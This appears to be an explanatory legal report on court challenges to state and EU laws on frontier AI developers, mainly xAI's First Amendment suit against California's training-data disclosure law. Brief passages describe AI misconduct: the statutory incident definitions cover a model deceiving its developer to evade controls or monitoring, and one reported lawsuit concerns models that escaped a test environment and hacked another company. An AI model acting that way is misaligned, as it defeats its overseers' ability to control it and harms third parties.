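# Legal challenges to obligations imposed on frontier AI developers

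## What must frontier AI developers do, and how can a duty be challenged in court?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Between 2024 and 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed laws that regulate these companies directly. The laws require them to publish documents about safety and training data and to notify officials of serious failures. Some also provide for outside audits or inspections by a regulator. A company that thinks a duty is unlawful can challenge it in court. In the United States, it will usually rely on the Constitution, which limits a state's power to force a business to speak, take its property or regulate what it does outside the state. The EU has its own courts and grounds of challenge.

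By early December 2026, only one developer, Elon Musk's xAI, had sued over duties of this sort, once in California and once in Colorado. Nobody appears to have sued over the three state laws on catastrophic risk, so any prediction of how they would fare in court has to be based on cases about other industries and technologies.

### Developers and deployers

The three state safety laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, define the developers they cover in almost the same words. SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the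 previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and the most demanding duties apply only to this group.

New York and Illinois use both numbers. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thinks the three laws look deliberately coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York adding incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adding the audit. The shared compute threshold is crude, because a model trained with less compute falls outside all three laws however capable it is. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

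A deployer is a company that uses or offers an AI system for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, often without having trained the model. The term can be confusing because the statutes use the verb "deploy" for a developer's release of a model for other people to use. A developer that runs its own hiring tool is also a deployer of that tool.

### What the laws require

Five laws carry the main duties.

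| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10²⁶ training operations), with extra duties for large ones (over $500 million in annual revenue) | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
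| California AB 2013 | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies generative AI for public use in California; no compute or revenue threshold | Publish a summary of training data covering twelve items | None in the text | In force since 1 January 2026, for systems released since 1 January 2022 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the oversight costs | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
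| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As New York, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Keep technical documentation; adopt a copyright policy; publish a training-data summary. For systemic risk: evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

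The state penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, while the European ceiling is 3%. The million-dollar penalties in California and New York also apply only to large frontier developers, even though smaller ones must produce a short transparency report and report incidents.

Analyses of the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act describe a law that will never take effect. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with a text close to California's. In Illinois, the duties start in two stages. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures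 Act* (SB 315) postpones the safety framework and the audit to 2028. Its clauses on transparency reports and incident reports have no later date, so they start with the rest of the Act in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same two stages.

### Five kinds of duty

The legal objection to a duty depends mostly on what the duty requires a company to do, and much less on which state imposed it. There are five kinds of duty: to publish information, report to government, submit to audits or evaluations, secure models, and refrain from training or releasing them.

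Duties to publish form the largest group. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, follow and publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which the company would judge a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the measures it would then take, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the dangers of using its own models internally. The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,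 or by evading the control of its developer or user.

California lets the company decide what its framework says, including its thresholds and safeguards. The company must then follow the framework, and a breach can bring the same penalty as failing to publish one. The company may revise the framework if it posts the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The duty is therefore partly about speech and partly about conduct, which complicates a First Amendment challenge. It also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. New York's wording slightly weakens that incentive by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

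Every frontier developer must also issue a transparency report for each new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly post at release, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless made reasonably and in good faith. New York and Illinois have matching provisions.

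AB 2013 also requires developers to publish information, in this case about their training data. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists twelve items a developer must disclose, including the sources or owners of its datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, whether it bought or licensed them, when it collected the data and whether it used synthetic data. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It covers a two-person start-up with a public chatbot in the same way as OpenAI. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the statute calls for a "high-level" summary without defining the term, provides no compliance mechanism and does not protect trade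 secrets. The lack of trade secret protection probably partly explains why a developer challenged AB 2013 in court but not SB 53, which has a redaction clause.

Reports to government differ from publications because the public does not see them. The trigger is a "critical safety incident", which under all three state laws means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
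- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery of the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. All three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. They also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if officials have designated one.

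Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the framework and transparency rules. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but can insist on precautions such as review on its own premises or limits on note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The audit requirement is therefore also a publishing duty, and an unusual one because the developer must publish someone else's assessment of it.

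The three state laws require a developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights and then do what it described, but they set no technical standard for security. The EU AI Act imposes a cybersecurity duty directly on providers of models with systemic risk.

Duties to refrain from an activity are the least common kind. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement covers the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people. It need not cover the safety of any model, though the New York office prescribes the form and may ask for more. A developer's lawyers would notice that this requirement, though registration in practice, is written as a ban on training and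 release until a company has filed.

SB 53 also protects employees with safety responsibilities from retaliation when they report catastrophic dangers or violations. This employment rule is not one of the five kinds.

### Three routes into a US court

A developer can sue before anyone has accused it of a violation. The Eleventh Amendment shields states from most suits in federal court, so the developer sues the official who would enforce the law and asks the judge to forbid that official from enforcing it. The Supreme Court approved this approach in *Ex parte Young* (1908). This is why xAI sued Rob Bonta and Philip Weiser, the attorneys general of California and Colorado, in its two cases.

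The company can also wait to be sued. If an attorney general seeks a penalty, the company can argue that the statute is unconstitutional, and it gains some narrower defences, such as that its model falls below the compute threshold or that it made the disputed statement in good faith. But by waiting, it risks the penalty and loses the choice of court. State attorneys general will normally bring these cases in state court. Under a doctrine that began with *Younger v. Harris* (1971), a federal judge will usually decline to interfere with a state enforcement action already under way, so a developer that wants a federal judge has to sue before the state does.

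The third possible plaintiff is the federal government. It can sue a state, arguing that federal law displaces the state's rules, or join a company's existing case. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. However, the federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

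### Standing and preliminary injunctions

A plaintiff needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct causes and a court order would remedy. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a company can sue before breaking the law if it intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the statute arguably prohibits, and if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. Large frontier developers should meet this test easily, because the statutes' definitions cover them. A smaller frontier developer would find a credible threat harder to show, because the million-dollar penalty clauses don't apply to it. A company that challenged the Illinois audit requirement today might also find this harder, because the duty doesn't begin for more than a year.

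AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. The attorney general would probably enforce it through California's unfair competition law, which lets the attorney general seek civil penalties for business practices that violate other statutes.

Cases take years, so plaintiffs usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an early order that stops enforcement while the case continues. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In speech cases, a plaintiff that shows it will probably win can usually meet the other requirements too, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable. Publishing a trade secret can also cause irreparable harm,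 because the information cannot be made secret again.

The losing side can appeal at once, which makes these early rulings influential, but they are only predictions. A judge who refuses an injunction has found that the plaintiff has not shown it will probably win, and the plaintiff may still win later on a fuller record.

### Facial challenges and the reach of a victory

A plaintiff can bring a facial challenge, arguing that a law is invalid in general, or an as-applied challenge, arguing only that it is invalid for that plaintiff in those circumstances. Facial challenges have always been hard to win, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) made them harder. Florida and Texas had restricted how social media platforms moderate content, and a trade association brought facial challenges to both laws. The Supreme Court set aside both appeal rulings because the lower courts had considered a few prominent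 applications, such as Facebook's news feed, and ignored the rest. A court must first determine every activity and actor the law covers, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment. It may strike the law down only if those applications substantially outweigh the lawful ones.

SB 53 is awkward to challenge as a whole because its requirements differ in kind. Some are hard to object to, such as disclosing a model's release date and a way to contact the developer. Others call for the company's opinion about how a catastrophe might happen. A plaintiff attacking the whole statute would have to show that the second group far outweighs the first. The California and New York acts also contain severability clauses, so a court can strike one provision and leave the others in force. A plaintiff would therefore do better to challenge a single duty.

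*Moody* is less of an obstacle to a challenge that narrow. The frontier laws apply to a handful of companies that must all produce much the same documents, while the social media laws covered many services that worked in different ways. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided weeks after *Moody*, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld a facial injunction against a California requirement that online businesses write reports on risks to children, reasoning that the requirement raised the same First Amendment problem every time it applied.

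A successful challenge may then protect only the developer that brought it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which block a policy for everyone. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but should go no further. The case concerned a federal policy, but the reasoning is about the powers of federal courts, so it also applies to injunctions against state officials. If one developer obtained an order against SB 53, California could still enforce the law against that developer's competitors.

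Plaintiffs can get around this by bringing a class action, and a trade association can do so by seeking relief for its members. Precedent matters more than either. A published decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, binds federal trial courts in nine western states, whoever the plaintiff was. Federal courts in New York and Illinois, which belong to other circuits, could consider the decision but would not have to follow it.

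### Three levels of First Amendment scrutiny

Most of the serious objections to the publishing duties are about compelled speech, which is speech the law requires. Whether they succeed depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies.

- Strict scrutiny is the hardest. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- The *Central Hudson* test, from a 1980 case about advertising by an electricity company, is intermediate and applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary.
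- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is lenient and applies to compelled commercial disclosures of factual, uncontroversial information. The state needs a reasonable connection between the disclosure and a legitimate interest, and the requirement must not be unduly burdensome.

In the litigation over AB 2013, xAI argues for strict scrutiny and California argues for a much more lenient standard. *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, calls California's standard "rational basis", a term lawyers also use for the minimal review of ordinary economic regulation. The article reports that supporters of the state laws fear a broad ruling for xAI would also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

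### Why nobody has sued over the safety laws, and who has sued over what

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months without a known challenge. No developer appears to have explained why it hasn't sued, but the public record suggests some plausible reasons. One is that the law's approach has support, including from a major developer. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the framework the three states share as the basis for a de facto national standard, so it would look inconsistent if it sued to overturn that framework. Some who are wary of prescriptive rules also approve. John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast.

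The low cost of compliance is another likely reason the major developers have not sued. California's legislature found in SB 53 that they were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue. They could also redact trade secrets, so they had little to gain from a lawsuit. Neither reason means they accept that the law is valid, and a developer facing its first penalty might decide to challenge it.

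The other two states may have seen no lawsuits yet because their laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. xAI sued over AB 2013 three days before that law took effect, and over Colorado's law less than three months before it was then due to take effect. A suit against the RAISE Act or SB 315 could still be filed in the last weeks of 2026.

Two suits so far have challenged duties on AI developers:

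- *xAI v. Bonta*, filed on 29 December 2025 in federal court in California, attacks AB 2013. National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026) describes the claims that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation; xAI also calls it unconstitutionally vague. The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.
- *xAI v. Weiser*, filed on 9 April 2026 in federal court in Colorado, attacks that state's SB 24-205, a law against algorithmic discrimination that binds developers and deployers alike. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, lists four grounds: free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection.

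Two more suits, both from November 2026, run in the opposite direction and seek to restrain developers:

- Online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).
- *California v. OpenAI*, which the state filed on 16 November, concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes.

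## Can a state make developers publish a summary of their training data?

California can for now, because no court has stopped it from enforcing AB 2013, which requires these summaries. The only judge to rule so far denied xAI a preliminary injunction but thought the company had a real chance of winning later. xAI appealed. The appeal depends mostly on which First Amendment test applies to compelled disclosures about a product, and the answer will also matter for many laws unrelated to training data.

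### The case so far

A developer must post its summary before it makes a generative AI system available to Californians, and again before each substantial update. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the duty covers free systems as well as paid ones. Several of the twelve items require only a number or a yes or no, but others require some explanation. The developer must describe how its datasets further the system's intended purpose and, if it cleaned or modified them, why.

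xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now goes by SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 in the federal trial court for the Central District of California. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January, the company acknowledged that it had already posted a limited, high-level disclosure as a precaution. It feared that California would find this insufficient and demand details that rivals could use.

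In January, Sokhansanj (2026) pointed out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted disclosures without suing. At that point, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcing the law, so xAI was challenging a level of detail that no one had yet demanded. This makes its speech claim harder to judge, because a court cannot easily weigh the burden of a disclosure, or its value to customers, without knowing how detailed it has to be.

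Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591) and in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California filed its answer on 15 July. A week later, two outside groups filed amicus briefs (arguments from non-parties) supporting the state. One was the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates for free speech. The other was Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit that works on the legal side of technological safety, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups.

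Bernal paused the case in his own court during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Developers have to publish their summaries in the meantime.

### Is the summary commercial speech?

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that require a company to say something, because such laws regulate the content of its speech. California's main way to avoid strict scrutiny is to show that the summary is commercial speech, to which courts apply more lenient tests.

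xAI based its case for strict scrutiny on three precedents. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, post a notice that the state offered free or cheap ones. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and other contested content.

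*Riley* and *NIFLA* help xAI less than its motion suggests. The fundraisers in *Riley* were asking for charitable donations, which the Supreme Court treats as fully protected speech, and the compelled statement interrupted their appeal. xAI describes *NIFLA* as a strict scrutiny case, but the Court did not have to apply that test because it found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Both decisions establish that a compelled statement of fact is still compelled speech, but California does not need to deny that.

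On appeal, xAI added the argument that the required disclosure is not commercial speech. The Supreme Court has described commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, and xAI argued that a web page about datasets does not propose one. The company also said that it had no economic motive to publish the information and did not want to.

Bernal had used a broader definition, relying on Ninth Circuit decisions that treat a compelled disclosure as commercial if it gives people information about a transaction they are making or might make. That covers information for someone choosing between Grok and a rival model. Bernal gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data, to judge whether the model is reliable enough for their purpose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure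 Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a legal blog run mostly by law professors, reproduces long extracts from his order.

The best precedent for this reasoning is *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), a Ninth Circuit decision about drug prices. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report pricing information to a state agency, which publishes it unless it is a trade secret. The court upheld the law, reasoning that the usual definition of commercial speech was developed for advertisements, which companies publish by choice, and fits compulsory reports badly. The Oregon reports counted as commercial speech because they conveyed economic information about particular products and had no expressive meaning of their own.

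*Stolfi* also addresses xAI's point about motive, because the Ninth Circuit observed there that courts often treat product disclosures as commercial even when publishing them hurts the company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) gave the example of a tobacco seller, which has no economic reason to tell customers about health risks.

xAI tried to distinguish the Oregon law because manufacturers report to an agency there, while AB 2013 makes developers publish the information themselves. The difference is real but doesn't help xAI much. Whether speech is commercial depends mainly on what it conveys and to whom, and in Oregon the same information reaches the same public by a different route. The fact that Oregon withholds trade secrets matters more, but chiefly to xAI's separate claim that California is taking its property.

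Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology made two further points against xAI. First, xAI took its narrow definition of commercial speech from a Supreme Court decision that says such speech is "usually defined" that way, which leaves room for other kinds. Second, xAI's lawyers readily compared training data to ingredients when they argued at the February hearing that its data were trade secrets, and states have long required ingredient labels.

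California has the stronger argument on this question, at least against xAI. Its position would be weaker against a developer that sells nothing. AB 2013 covers free systems and makes no general exception for models whose weights anyone can download, so it could apply to volunteers who give a model away. Their users are not obviously parties to a commercial transaction. xAI can't rely on that example, because it sells access to Grok and its free-speech claim is an as-applied challenge.

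### Is California targeting a viewpoint?

xAI also argued that California was discriminating by viewpoint, which courts treat as an especially serious First Amendment violation. It offered two kinds of evidence.

California's law exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence. xAI called these exemptions a sign that the state thinks some ideas are important enough to keep secret and others are not. Sokhansanj considered the argument weak, and it is hard to see what opinion the state favours by exempting flight software.

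xAI also cited a state senate analysis of the bill, which presented disclosure as a way to "identify and mitigate biases" and referred to "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". The company argued that because training data shape a model's output, California was trying to influence Grok's opinions indirectly. Bernal replied that the second phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from a legislator. He found nothing in the statute to suggest that the state wanted to control models' output.

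Bernal's reply dealt with only part of the evidence. The milder phrase appears elsewhere in the analysis, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quoted that passage to show the state's aim. Concern about bias was therefore one of the reasons for the law. A better answer is that none of the twelve items concerns bias, and that the word often has no political meaning in this context. The group gave the example of a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which would predict weekend traffic poorly. Still, each time California or its allies defend the law as a remedy for bias, they give xAI something to quote. The state has a stronger argument when it cites customers who want to compare products.

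### *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*?

If the summary is commercial speech, a court must choose between the lenient *Zauderer* test and the intermediate *Central Hudson* test. In *Zauderer*, an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about its services and that customers benefit from those facts. The Court applied the same test to advertisements for bankruptcy advice in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010).

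Both cases concerned potentially misleading advertisements. xAI argues that *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that correct or prevent deception, and nobody accuses xAI of deceiving customers about its training data. California and its supporters argue that the test covers compelled commercial disclosures in general.

Bernal ended up between the two sides. He wrote that he might be inclined to find AB 2013's disclosures factual, noncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which is what *Zauderer* requires. But he thought the Supreme Court had rarely used the test outside misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson*. (He also wrote that xAI had asked for *Zauderer*. This was probably a slip, since the company's motion doesn't cite the case and the lenient test would hurt it.)

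This is the most vulnerable part of the order, because the Ninth Circuit had already answered the question in *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019). Berkeley required phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The Ninth Circuit held that a state or city may compel disclosures for purposes such as public health, rejecting an industry association's argument that *Zauderer* applied only to deception. A larger panel of the same court had taken the same view earlier that year in a case about warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks. Trial judges in California have to follow both decisions.

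Bernal based his use of the *Central Hudson* test on a passage in *Milavetz* about *In re R.M.J.* (1982), in which the Supreme Court had applied that test to advertisements that were not inherently misleading. But *R.M.J.* concerned limits on what lawyers could say, and *Central Hudson* also arose from a ban on advertising. The usual reason for having a separate test for disclosure rules is that they give customers more information, while a ban deprives them of it.

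Other federal appeals courts have also applied *Zauderer* to disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception, such as labels showing where meat comes from and labels on products containing mercury. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes xAI's narrow reading as a minority position, but warns that it could gain ground because courts have become less predictable about compelled disclosure since *NIFLA*.

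Both xAI and California can cite *NIFLA*. The Supreme Court refused in that case to apply *Zauderer* to a factual notice, which supports xAI. It reasoned that the notice concerned services provided by the state, whereas *Zauderer* concerned the speaker's own services, and that abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". But the court added that it was not questioning purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, and California can rely on that statement. A summary of Grok's training data describes xAI's own product, so it is closer to those disclosures than to the notice in *NIFLA*.

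It remains unclear how much controversy is too much. The Ninth Circuit upheld Berkeley's phone notice despite disagreement about the dangers of radiation, because the notice didn't force shops to take sides in a heated political dispute. It later blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because the science was in dispute. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted work. Training AI on such work is controversial, but a developer can answer without saying whether the practice is right.

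Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court cited *Zauderer* when it told lower courts how to assess social media disclosure rules that were not about deceptive advertising. But the court was giving instructions for further proceedings and did not decide how far the *Zauderer* test extends, so the citation is weak support. *CTIA* is much stronger support, at least until the Supreme Court rules otherwise.

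### Would the law pass?

AB 2013 would probably survive under *Zauderer*. Most of the twelve items require statements of fact. Developers write the summaries in their own words and can add any context they like, so it is difficult to argue that the state is forcing them to convey a misleading message. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI has dropped its argument that the disclosures are non-factual or controversial. If so, its main remaining argument under this test is that the burden is too great.

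The items about purpose are the hardest to defend. A developer that removed hateful or sexual material from its data might have to explain why, which could involve the kind of contested judgment that troubled the Ninth Circuit in *X Corp.* Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied that there is nothing controversial about why developers clean data. That is true of deleting duplicates, but less obviously so of filtering political content. A court may still apply *Zauderer* to a law that requires companies to give reasons. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi applied the test to a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares.

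The burden that matters under *Zauderer* is the burden on speech. San Francisco's warning about sugary drinks failed because it would have filled a fifth of every advertisement and crowded out the advertiser's message. A summary on a developer's website doesn't displace the developer's other speech. xAI says it would have to find and catalogue information about every dataset it has used for models released since 2022, but this compliance work would not stop the company from saying anything. Its fear of losing trade secrets is more serious but fits better under its property claim. The Knight Institute also favours a relaxed test and finds no undue burden on xAI's speech, according to its summary, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

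The case would be closer under *Central Hudson*, and accounts of Bernal's order differ on how he resolved that question. The Volokh Conspiracy's headline says that the law "likely" does not violate the First Amendment, but the extracts in the post support a more limited conclusion. Bernal wrote that xAI's suggestion that no customer could use the summaries "strains credulity". But he also wrote that evidence might later show that the summaries were of limited use, or that the law was broader than its purpose required. xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, gives the same interpretation.

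xAI could challenge this reasoning on the burden of proof. Bernal accepted that *Central Hudson* requires the state to justify its law, but he refused the injunction because he lacked the information to decide. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that whoever bears the burden of proof at trial also bears it at the injunction stage. If California has to justify the law, a gap in the evidence should count against California. The Ninth Circuit could avoid this problem by upholding the result under *Zauderer*, which requires the state to prove much less.

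xAI argued that customers care how well a model performs, and that they learn more from the reports it already publishes on its models' outputs than they would from a list of inputs. It also argued that only competitors have the expertise to use information about datasets. That last claim seems too strong. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology listed business customers with specific reasons to ask about training data, such as companies worried about copyright liability and financial advisers who have to explain their methods to clients. It also mentioned parents, since researchers have found images of child sexual abuse in several prominent training datasets. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose whether a dataset contains such images, but people could check if a developer named its sources.

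These examples depend on how specific the summaries are. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, data from partnerships and information from users. Popular AI notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works, so a summary may give an illustrator some leads but no definite answer about a particular drawing. California tells the court that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to reveal. At that level of detail, both the burden on developers and the benefit to the public look small. If California demanded more detail to show that the summaries are useful, xAI's complaints about trade secrets would become more convincing. The state would have to find a defensible level of detail between these extremes under *Central Hudson*, but mostly not under *Zauderer*.

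### What the appeal could change

Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges at the 18 November hearing seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyers where the state's power to demand information ends.

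Customers might want to know almost anything about a product, so it is fair to ask what limits a state's power to require disclosures. California's best answer is that *Zauderer* does not cover disclosures that are controversial or unduly burdensome. Bernal also noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest. These limits would not stop a state from requiring a great deal of uncontroversial technical information.

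How far the decision reaches will depend on the court's reasoning as well as on who wins.

| Ruling | What the court might hold | Effect on other disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow win for California | xAI has not yet shown that it will probably succeed | Small; the case returns to Bernal for evidence |
| Broad win for California | Factual product disclosures are commercial speech, and *Zauderer* governs them | Strong protection for factual disclosures in the nine western states; less certain for duties to give opinions about risk |
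| Narrow win for xAI | Particular items go too far, or the law is too vague or takes xAI's trade secrets | Mostly limited to AB 2013 and laws with the same defect |
| Broad win for xAI | Only speech that proposes a transaction is commercial, so other public disclosures face strict scrutiny | Serious danger to SB 53 and to many ordinary rules on finance, health and the environment |

A broad win for xAI is the least likely of the four outcomes at this stage. A three-judge panel must follow the Ninth Circuit's earlier published decisions, including *CTIA* and *Stolfi*, unless the Supreme Court has undermined them. xAI would probably need a larger Ninth Circuit panel, or the Supreme Court, to adopt its definition of commercial speech. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though developers would certainly cite it against the RAISE Act and SB 315.

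The court could also agree with Bernal that *Central Hudson* applies. States could still require disclosures, but they would need evidence that each one helps and that a less demanding rule would not be enough. Transformer reports that such a ruling alone would give companies a stronger basis for suing and could delay legislation. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to prepare for such scrutiny by asking for facts instead of judgments, tying each disclosure to a product, and not making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. By those criteria, AB 2013 is one of the easier transparency laws to defend, so a loss for California would be a bad sign for more ambitious ones.

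The Supreme Court could still change the law that the Ninth Circuit is applying. The drug manufacturers asked it to review *Stolfi* (No. 25-1018, under the name of a new Oregon official), and xAI supported them in March with its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology described a related application to pause the ruling (No. 25A806) as still pending. The outcome of both requests is unclear, but the Ninth Circuit judges were still citing *Stolfi* in November, so the Supreme Court had evidently not overturned it by then.

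## Can a state make developers publish how they judge catastrophic risk?

A state can probably make developers publish basic facts about a model and the results of safety tests they have already run, but it may not be able to make them publish their opinions about how a catastrophe could happen and how they would prevent one. California's SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. No court has ruled on it, but since 2024 the Ninth Circuit has blocked three other California requirements that made companies report their judgments on contested subjects, the latest in November 2026.

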